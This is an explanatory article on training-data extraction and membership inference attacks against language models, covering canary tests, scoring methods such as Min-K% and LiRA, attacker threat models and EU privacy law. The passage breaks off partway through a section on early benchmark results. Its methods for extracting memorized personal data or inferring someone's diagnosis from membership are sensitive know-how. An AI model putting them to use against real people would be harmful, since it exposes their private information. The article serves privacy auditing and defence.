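# Training-data extraction and membership inference in language models: what canary tests show about real privacy risk

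## How language models store training text, and how attacks on them are scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. This training data comes largely from web pages, books and code, but it can also contain phone numbers, private emails or medical notes. Models sometimes reproduce pieces of it, and researchers study two attacks that exploit this. Training-data extraction means prompting a model to output training text it has memorized. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data.

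A canary is a made-up record that a tester plants in the training data, containing a secret such as a random number. Testers use canaries because they know what the secret is, how many copies were planted, and which equally random secrets were left out. They rarely know any of this about a real person's phone number.

### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses the example "once upon a", after which a model whose training data include fairy tales will probably give "time" the highest probability.

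Tokenizers split numbers differently, which matters here because many secrets are numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The token counts for two Claude models in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) also fit three-digit grouping.

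Take an invented sentence: "Dana's new number is 555-0142." Its probability under a model is the product of the next-token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\Pr(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood of the text. With base-2 logarithms and the sign flipped, this sum is a number of bits, which is low for text the model predicts well. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call this total the log-perplexity. Elsewhere, "perplexity" usually means 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 10 then corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

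For each of the last four digits of Dana's number, a model whose training data lacked the sentence might treat all ten possible digits as equally likely. The correct four digits together would then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. A model that trained on the sentence many times might give each correct digit a probability of 0.9, so the four together would have a probability of 0.66, or 0.6 bits.

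If the tokenizer groups digits by threes, "0142" becomes "014" and "2". With every number equally likely, the total log-loss is still 13.3 bits, but the perplexity over those digits rises from 10 to 100 because the same bits are averaged over two tokens instead of four. Total bits are therefore safer than perplexity for comparing two models on the same secret.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate decoding procedure picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same continuation. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely tokens.

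An attacker can get different results from greedy decoding and sampling. Suppose the correct digit is the most likely choice at each of the four steps, but with a probability of only 0.3. Greedy decoding outputs Dana's number every time, while sampling outputs it about once in 123 attempts.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling would extract. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding ended the continuation with an ellipsis where the book has a period, so it never produced the exact text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step had a 14.3% chance of producing it, or about one in seven tries.

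Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a whole text, without generating any samples. This gives a graded measure instead of a yes or no. Cooper and colleagues point out that a text with a probability of 0.5 should appear about once in 2 samples and one with a probability of 0.002 about once in 500, but a greedy test treats them alike if it recovers both. Using probabilities is also more sensitive than checking generated text. The canary experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compare the likelihood of the true code with that of other possible codes, which can detect slight increases even when the generated answers contain no trace of the code. The exposure score is based on the true code's rank in this comparison.

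### How data get into a model

Dana's sentence could have entered training at any of several stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a broad collection of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released together with their training data. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text.

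Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models now include a mid-training stage. Their own mix draws on pull requests, commit histories and build logs, and commit histories routinely contain names and email addresses.

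Post-training then shapes the model for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its two main techniques: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on specific datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens.

Fine-tuning also happens long after a model's release, when an organization such as a hospital or bank trains it further on its own records. These datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but a much larger share of the data may be confidential.

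Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people fine-tune a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced this method. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of the frozen weight matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. A pair of rank 16 (one matrix 16 columns wide, the other 16 rows high) holds 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times. An adapter therefore has much less capacity to store individual records than the full model, and the leakage figures further down support this.

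### Memorizing a text and learning a pattern

A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" has not leaked a record, because countless texts contain that fact and removing any one of them from training would not change the completion. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model may output the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 because it can calculate them, whether or not the answer was in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) observe in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* that a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because John Doe is a common placeholder name.

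Memorization means that the model gives a specific training text a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Measuring it requires an estimate of that general predictability, which can come from a reference model whose training did not include the text. Dana's four digits take 13.3 bits to encode under the untrained model and 0.6 under the trained one, and training on the sentence accounts for the 12.7-bit difference. For "France", both models would give nearly the same high probability, so the difference would be close to zero. Morris and colleagues base their measure of "unintended memorization" on this subtraction.

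Memorization and generalization are easy to confuse on ordinary prose. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model and collected training sequences that it completed word for word, producing the next 25 tokens when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some were counting sequences or simple patterns. Others had near-copies in the data that the exact filter had missed, and a stricter filter brought the share down to around 1%. So the 40% is a poor estimate of harmless generalization. Dana's number can still leak if one copy is deleted from the data but a reworded copy stays.

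Tiwari and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than retraining. They checked whether a continuation also scored highly after unrelated prompts. For the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labeled memorized did so, and therefore looked merely common. The check is a rough substitute for retraining. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 text pairs for which they did retrain. Even so, a raw count of reproduced text can clearly overstate memorization by a lot. Random digits make good canaries because they largely avoid this problem, since general knowledge of language barely helps to predict them.

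Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that memorization happens during training and that the memorized text is stored in the weights. Extraction is one way to reveal that text, so a failed attempt does not prove that the text is absent from the weights.

### Why repetition and rarity matter

A language model can't store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random bit strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds at 8 billion parameters, a model of that size can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token for a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The model must therefore store almost nothing about most texts, and the privacy risk comes from the exceptions that it stores in more detail.

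Repeating a text in the training data increases extractable memorization, because each time the text comes up, the update pushes the weights toward predicting it. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this effect of repetition as the most widely corroborated result in this literature. Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a text.

The number of times a canary or document appears in training is its dose. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset in 1 to 50 copies and trained LoRA adapters on it. Training made three passes over the data, so a secret with 10 copies appeared 30 times. At least half of the secrets could be extracted from LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B at 10 copies, and from Gemma-3-1B at 50. The share stayed below half at every number of copies tested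 for VaultGemma-1B, whose developers had pretrained it with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of training).

A model can predict a common phrase from thousands of similar ones, but it can predict a random number well only by storing it, because nothing else in the data helps. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Given the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the remaining digits. The network had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the news articles by rote, and the researchers stopped training before it began to overfit. The experiment shows that a model can store an odd detail while it is still learning the general patterns well, but the network was too small by current standards for the result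 to indicate how often modern models leak data.

The worst case combines the two: a number that nobody could guess, in an email signature that hundreds of message threads repeat.

### Counting an attack's errors

A membership inference attack gives each candidate text a score, such as how many fewer bits the text takes to encode under the attacked model than under a reference model. The tester picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are members (texts that were in the training data) and the other 9,000 are non-members.

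| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

In this example, an attack tests 10,000 candidate texts, of which 1,000 are members (texts in the training data), and flags 200 members and 90 non-members. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged, 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of members among all candidates, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are members, 200 of 290, or 69%.

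A lower threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is convenient but can be very misleading, because it includes thresholds that no attacker would use, such as those that wrongly flag more than half of all non-members.

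In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue against scoring attacks by average accuracy. They compare two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous. They also tested a simple real attack on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and much later work does so.

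An attack that flags texts at random catches 1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that caught 82.6% of members at the same false-positive rate when all of GPT-2's weights were fine-tuned on news articles. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter instead, the attack caught 1.5%, barely better than chance. For the much larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. A leakage figure for a fine-tuned model therefore means little unless the fine-tuning method is also given.

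Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the share of candidates that are members. The attack in the table flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. If only 100 of the 10,000 candidates were members, the same rates would flag 20 members and 99 non-members, and precision would drop from 69% to 17%. If half the candidates were members, precision would be 95%.

In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued that pools with few members are more realistic. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) re-tested LiRA, a leading attack, on image and purchase-record classifiers. Members made up 10% of candidates or less, and the attacker could not tune the threshold on the target model's own training data. The attack's precision often fell from near-perfect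 to much lower.

In a canary test, the tester sets the prevalence, which is the share of candidates that are members. Noor and colleagues planted 800 secrets and held back 1,000 comparable ones as controls, so 44% of their candidates were members. Precision computed on that pool would depend on this choice as much as on the model. The true-positive and false-positive rates do not depend on the mix, which is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues prefer them.

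## Who attacks, with what access, and what harm follows

A spammer, an ex-partner and a company that buys artificial patient records could all attack the same language model, and each would learn something different. A threat model describes one such attacker by their goal, their access to the model, what they already know, and how many queries they can make. A measured leak rate applies only to the threat model that the tester chose. A rate measured for an attacker who can read token probabilities may be far too high for one who has only a chat window.

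### Goal, access, prior knowledge and queries

An attacker may attempt extraction or membership inference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) classes both as record-level attacks because each targets one specific training example.

Attackers' access to a model varies a lot. Someone using an ordinary chatbot sees only text replies, while some programming interfaces also return token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability of any text and skip any filters the developer's service applies to replies. A buyer of synthetic data (records that a model generates to imitate real ones) may never query the model. Makhlouf and colleagues call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to internals such as the weights "white-box". They note that extraction works in both settings, with stronger guarantees in the white-box one.

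Attackers may already know nothing, a name, the text that comes before the secret, a list of candidates or the whole record. The more they know, the less information they need from the model. A stranger who wants the last four digits of Dana's number must choose among 10,000 endings, which takes 13.3 bits. Someone who has found four numbers in an old address book and wants to know which is Dana's needs only 2 bits. A leak too weak to identify the right ending among 10,000 could still be enough to pick the right number out of four.

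The query budget matters because sampling is random. If a number has probability $p$ of appearing in one sample, the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.002$, ten queries produce the number 2% of the time and 1,000 queries produce it 86% of the time. The attacker must still recognize the right number among hundreds of wrong ones, which is much easier with a list of candidates.

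Canary tests involve the same four choices. A tester who ranks the true last four digits of a planted phone number against the other 9,999 possibilities simulates a strong attacker, who has token probabilities, the text before the secret and a complete list of candidates. If the true digits rank first, the model has very probably stored them, but someone with only chat access might still never extract them.

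### Five attackers and what they gain

The entries below are typical cases. An attacker with more access or more queries would do better.

| Attacker | Access | Prior knowledge | Queries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk collector, who takes any personal data that comes out | Text replies | Nothing | Many thousands | Contact details of people the collector did not choose, mixed with invented ones |
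| Pursuer of one named person | Text replies | A name, perhaps a town or employer | Dozens to thousands | That person's number or address, if the model memorized it |
| Reader of a redacted document | Token probabilities or weights | The text around the gap, sometimes a list of candidates | At least one per candidate | The missing name, date or diagnosis |
| Holder of a full record | Usually token probabilities or weights | The whole record | A few, often plus a reference model | Evidence that the record was or was not in the training data |
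| Buyer of synthetic data | Only the synthetic records | Anything from nothing to a full record | None | Real details copied into the synthetic records, or signs that a known person was in the original data |

A bulk collector has trouble telling real data from invented data. When Makhlouf and colleagues extracted email addresses and phone numbers, they counted all values with the right format and, separately, those that also occur in the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails in the models' training data. A criminal without the training data cannot do this check and has only an unverified list. That may be good enough for spam, where a wrong address matters little, but it is a poor basis for identity theft.

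The pursuer needs only one correct answer, and the harm can be much worse, since a stalker may find out where someone lives. The harm depends heavily on whether the information is available elsewhere. A model that repeats a professor's office number from a staff directory adds little to what a search engine provides, but one that repeats a home address from a page its owner took down years ago makes that address available again.

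The attacker could be someone reading a redacted document, for example if a hospital trains a model on complete notes and later publishes the same notes with the names removed. The attacker puts each candidate name into the gap and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. The attacker also needs a reference model for comparison, because a correct answer isn't always a leak. Almost any model will fill in "insulin" after "she has type 1 diabetes and takes".

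The buyer of synthetic data has the weakest access, but the seller may have told them the data are anonymous, so they may pass the records on without protection. Testing for this leak needs different canaries, because the secret has to appear in the generated text.

### When membership gives away a diagnosis

An attacker who already has a person's full record learns at most one thing from membership inference, which is whether that record was in the training set. How much this reveals about the person depends on what the people in the set have in common.

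Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV fine-tunes a model on letters about its patients. Dana's employer has a letter in which her family doctor refers her to a specialist, without giving a reason or mentioning HIV. If the employer can establish that the clinic's model was trained on this letter, the employer learns that Dana was a patient there, and so learns her diagnosis, even if the model never outputs anything about her.

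The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes the same mechanism in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In a mild example, analysis of a supposedly anonymous data set shows that Alex was in the original data, and therefore that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A medical example starts from a chart that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three details about a person, and also knows that the person's record went into the chart, may be able to work out the diagnosis, for example if everyone in that person's group has the same illness. Someone who doesn't know whose records were included can't use the chart this way, but membership inference can supply that knowledge.

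An attack's error rates limit what the employer can conclude. Suppose the employer uses the attack from the earlier table of errors, which flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members, and 1 in 200 local people attends the clinic. A flag then raises the probability that Dana is a patient from 0.5% to 9%. But if the employer already thought it 20% likely, because a colleague had seen her in the waiting room, a flag raises the probability to 83%. The absence of a flag lowers the 20% only to 17%. The same attack is therefore much more dangerous when used by someone who already suspects something, and those people tend to be relatives, colleagues and neighbors.

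Membership in a general web crawl usually reveals little, because the people in it have almost nothing in common. A positive result shows that a text was online and that a crawler found it, and the attacker probably got the text from the web too. If the text comes from a stolen medical file, however, membership shows that the developer trained on stolen data, which the patient may want to prove. Membership in a crawl of a single support forum for abuse survivors would also be revealing, as much as membership in a set of a clinic's patient letters.

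A true-positive rate doesn't measure this harm. The clinic can use canaries to measure how often an attack identifies members, but canaries are made-up patients with no real diagnoses to expose. The clinic has to work out separately what membership would disclose about a real patient.

### Prompts, document stores and guesses

A chatbot can reveal personal information that its model never memorized. Many products search a store of documents and paste the best matches into the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Others insert notes saved from past conversations. If such text reaches the wrong user, it leaked from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

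Membership inference works on document stores too. Makhlouf and colleagues re-tested an attack called S2MIA, in which the attacker splits a document into two parts and sends one as a question. If the document is in the store, the search will probably find it, and the reply will closely resemble the original. If it isn't, the model answers from its training and the resemblance is weaker. The attack uses this resemblance and the reply's perplexity to decide whether the document is in the store. A company can stop this leak by deleting the document from the store, whereas removing a memorized text from the weights may require retraining. Testing the store takes a separate canary placed there, because a canary in the training data gives no information about the store.

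In attribute inference, a model may predict someone's age, location or occupation from the way they write, even if its training data contained no text by or about that person. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute this to reasoning from context, whereas extraction depends on memorization. The prediction can do real harm if it is right, and sometimes if it is wrong, but deleting the person's records from the training data would not prevent the prediction.

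The EDPB's draft guidelines propose a test for separating guesses from leaks that closely resembles the use of a reference model. The test compares a version of the data or model that includes John Smith's records with one that leaves them out. If both versions support the same conclusion about him, it comes from knowledge about people in general, but if only the version with his records supports it, his data have leaked. The EDPB's simplest illustration is the statement "Green is a popular colour", from which one might guess that Connor likes green. The guess is personal data about Connor, but the original statement is not.

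### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identified or identifiable people but not anonymous information. A developer therefore has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully but then makes the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation.

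The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in its opinion that this depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold. A model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

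Regulators must judge these likelihoods by what the GDPR calls "all the means reasonably likely to be used". The relevant factors include how the developer released the model, what additional information an attacker might have, how much time and money the attack would take, and what technology is available. The first three correspond to access, prior knowledge and query budget in a threat model. The attacker's goal counts for less. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB warns against relying on "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident.

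An internal model that only employees can access may need less testing than a public one, but the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as access through the product. An output filter can lower the risk from queries, but it doesn't protect against someone who has copied the weights.

The EDPB states that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks, so a low canary score from one weak attack would only slightly support a claim of anonymity. The likelihood must also be insignificant for "any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used, so an average leak rate isn't enough to establish anonymity. The EDPB adds in the draft guidelines that a technique can succeed "even if it only succeeds against a single individual in a larger dataset".

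For the EDPB, however, an inference counts as identification only if the attacker is confident enough in a particular result to treat that person differently. In one of its examples, someone infers the salaries of all of an organization's employees, gets one right, and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. Researchers prefer the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for much the same reason.

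### Changes since the 2024 opinion

The opinion relied on a 2014 document about anonymization, which the EDPB is now replacing. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026, and comments close on 30 October, according to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*. The draft follows the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another.

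The clinic's model could therefore be anonymous for a research partner that knows nothing about the patients, but not for Dana's employer. The clinic could rely on that difference only if the employer was unlikely to get access to the model. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, friends, journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, and publishing the weights would give all of them access. The EDPB also expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, so a model that is anonymous now may not remain so.

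A companion draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers how developers collect training data. It recommends using filters and excluding certain websites, which would reduce the personal data a model could memorize.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition. They also backed a new Article 88bis, which would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. None of this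 is law yet, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the likely date for Parliament's position. Article 88bis would make it easier to justify training on personal data, but it would not make the resulting model anonymous.

### Is memorization a marginal harm?

Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief for the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that regulators worry too much about memorization. He writes that models hold statistical relationships instead of records, and that rules that ignore this would hold back useful technology to address "marginal or mischaracterized harms". He reads the evidence as showing that models rarely reproduce training text, and that they mostly do so with text that was repeated in the training data and under contrived prompts. He cites an experiment on GPT-2 in which Nicholas Carlini and other researchers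 confirmed 604 verbatim extractions in more than 600,000 outputs, about 0.1%. People with a large online presence are most at risk, while a model is unlikely to repeat a private individual's details that appeared online only once.

US privacy law generally penalizes the disclosure or misuse of information, and Stout finds no major federal statute that treats model weights as stored personal data. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. A clinic whose model disclosed a patient's record could violate HIPAA, but a general AI developer whose web crawl contained the same record ordinarily would not.

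Stout is right that repetition matters a lot and that a chatbot's statement about a person is often an invention. His figures are weaker support for calling the harm marginal. A share of outputs doesn't measure a person's risk, because a bulk collector can discard 999 of every 1,000 outputs if generating them costs little. The 604 matches are also a minimum, because they include only those the researchers confirmed. Stout concedes that the usual tests use ordinary text and "do not directly answer" whether someone could induce a model to output sensitive personal information.

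He also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models memorize easily, but only the wording around the digits is predictable. His reassurance about details that appear only once concerns web-scale training, so it applies poorly to a clinic that fine-tunes a model on a small set of confidential letters and trains on each one several times.

European regulators have disagreed about whether models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority (Hamburg DPA, 2024) considered the model separately from the product around it and concluded that a chatbot might output personal data even though the model does not store any. According to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the authority reasoned that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals". This view is hard to reconcile with the social security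 number that Carlini and colleagues planted in a small network, because the network could store the digits only in its weights. Five months after Hamburg's conclusion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the general claim that models do not store personal data, holding that a model's parameters can retain such data in mathematical form.

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, by contrast, warned that language models can reproduce personal information word for word (BfDI, 2025). According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the office considers complete anonymization of AI models "generally not reliably possible". In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, which presents the results of the office's consultation, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) advised assuming, when in doubt, that personal data remain in the training data. That assumption is sensible, but it does not establish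 how much of the training data any given model has memorized.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that even a little memorized personal data typically brings a model under data protection law. Copyright law may be more lenient. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is "straightforward to extract". If they are right, a text that takes great effort to extract could fail to count as a copy, even while a person's data in the same model posed a more than insignificant risk under the EDPB's test. According to Stout, liability in the United States would usually arise only after the model had disclosed something.

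Privacy advocates object to more than leakage. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer from August 2024, lists the "regurgitation" of personal data as one concern among several. The group also objects that developers scrape people's writing without their knowledge and struggle to honor their data rights afterward. In *AI*, an October 2026 statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, founder Max Schrems makes a similar complaint about Article 88bis, calling the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". He objects that companies would use the data without consent, an objection that would hold even if their models never repeated any of it. Canary results can inform the argument with Stout, which is partly about how often models leak, but they can't settle whether developers should have taken the data.

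## Inferring whether a document was in the training data

Dana's employer has her referral letter and wants to know whether the clinic trained its model on it. The employer can only observe how the model responds to the letter and judge whether that response fits better with the letter having been in the training data or not. Membership inference is therefore a statistical test between these two hypotheses.

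In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some population of texts, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a text from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of text it received. If the fresh text came from a different population, the attacker could guess from the text alone. Several well-known tests of language models had this flaw because they drew the two kinds of text from different populations.

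The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best possible attack at any fixed false-positive rate. The attacker flags the text $x$ if this ratio is high enough:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{model} \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\text{model} \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole model, so attackers reduce the model to one number, usually based on the probabilities it gives to the text's tokens. This seems to make their attacks only slightly less effective. Jebreel and Sánchez note that attacks on a model's outputs are nearly as effective as attacks on its internals, because the final loss on a record is the strongest single predictor of membership.

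### Five membership scores

In the formulas below, $\ell_i$ is the log-probability that the model gives token $i$ after the tokens before it, $n$ is the number of tokens, and a higher score points toward membership. The simplest score averages the log-probabilities, which gives the average loss with its sign reversed:

$$s_{\text{loss}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i$$

Training on a text raises the probability a model assigns to it, but that probability also depends on how predictable the text is. A bland form letter gets a high probability and a letter full of unusual names gets a low one, whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues found the same problem when they tried a simple attack on an image classifier. The attack used the model's loss on each image, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where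 the evidence of membership should have been strongest, only 48% were in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss were.

The zlib ratio corrects for texts that are easy because they repeat themselves. It divides the total log-probability by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary file compressor:

$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

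A repetitive text has a low total loss, but it also compresses to a small size, so dividing the loss by the compressed size removes its advantage. However, zlib has no built-in information about English, so stock phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact me" still raise the score.

Min-K% ignores most stock phrases by averaging only the hardest tokens. If $M$ is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities (20% is a common choice), the score is

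$$s_{\text{Min-K}}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\ell_i$$

In Dana's letter, the tokens that Min-K% scores might be the digits of her phone number and her doctor's surname, where training on the letter would improve the model's predictions most. But the model may predict the surname well because it is a common name, and Min-K% doesn't estimate how well the model would have predicted it without the letter.

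A reference model supplies that estimate. If $\ell_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the log-probability under the reference model, the score is

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities, so researchers call this the reference ratio. Ideally, the reference model would differ from the attacked model only in not having trained on the text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several public models as references and found that most worked poorly. Large web datasets overlap, so a reference model from another developer may have trained on the same text.

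The reference ratio also doesn't show how large a difference must be to count as evidence that the model trained on a document. Suppose two letters each take 0.2 fewer bits per token under the clinic's model than under an average reference model, so the reference ratio treats them alike. For one letter, the scores of models that never trained on it have a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, so a gap of 0.2 is four standard deviations and would occur by chance about once in 30,000 cases. For the other letter, the standard deviation is 0.4 bits, and the same gap would occur by chance 31% of the time.

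Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to take this variation into account. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, half with the text and half without it, and records the score $s$ that each one gives the text. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and compares the heights of the two curves at the score from the attacked model:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

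Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores in each group. This is the Neyman-Pearson ratio computed from one score instead of the whole model. An "offline" version takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the text and measures how unusual the observed score would be among their scores, as in the example of the two letters. An attacker can train those models before choosing any targets.

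LiRA did better on text than simpler attacks, but its results were still modest. Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 for 20 passes over about half a million Wikipedia sentences and used 256 extra models for the attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA caught 1.4% of members, while the plain loss score caught 0.1%, the same as guessing.

LiRA works best when a model fits its training data much better than it fits new data. Jebreel and Sánchez found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss. A developer can compute this ratio without running an attack. Pretraining usually makes about one pass over an enormous dataset, so the two losses should be close and membership should be hard to infer. However, in the first results on large pretrained models, membership inference appeared to work much better than this reasoning predicts.

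### Why the early successes misled

Training hundreds of extra models at the scale of GPT-3 was infeasible, so in 2023 and 2024 researchers tried the scores that needed less compute on models that companies had already released. They seldom knew exactly what was in the training data and had to guess. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, counts Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA against LLaMA-30B, and 0.88 against GPT-3 on BookMIA, a similar benchmark of book excerpts.

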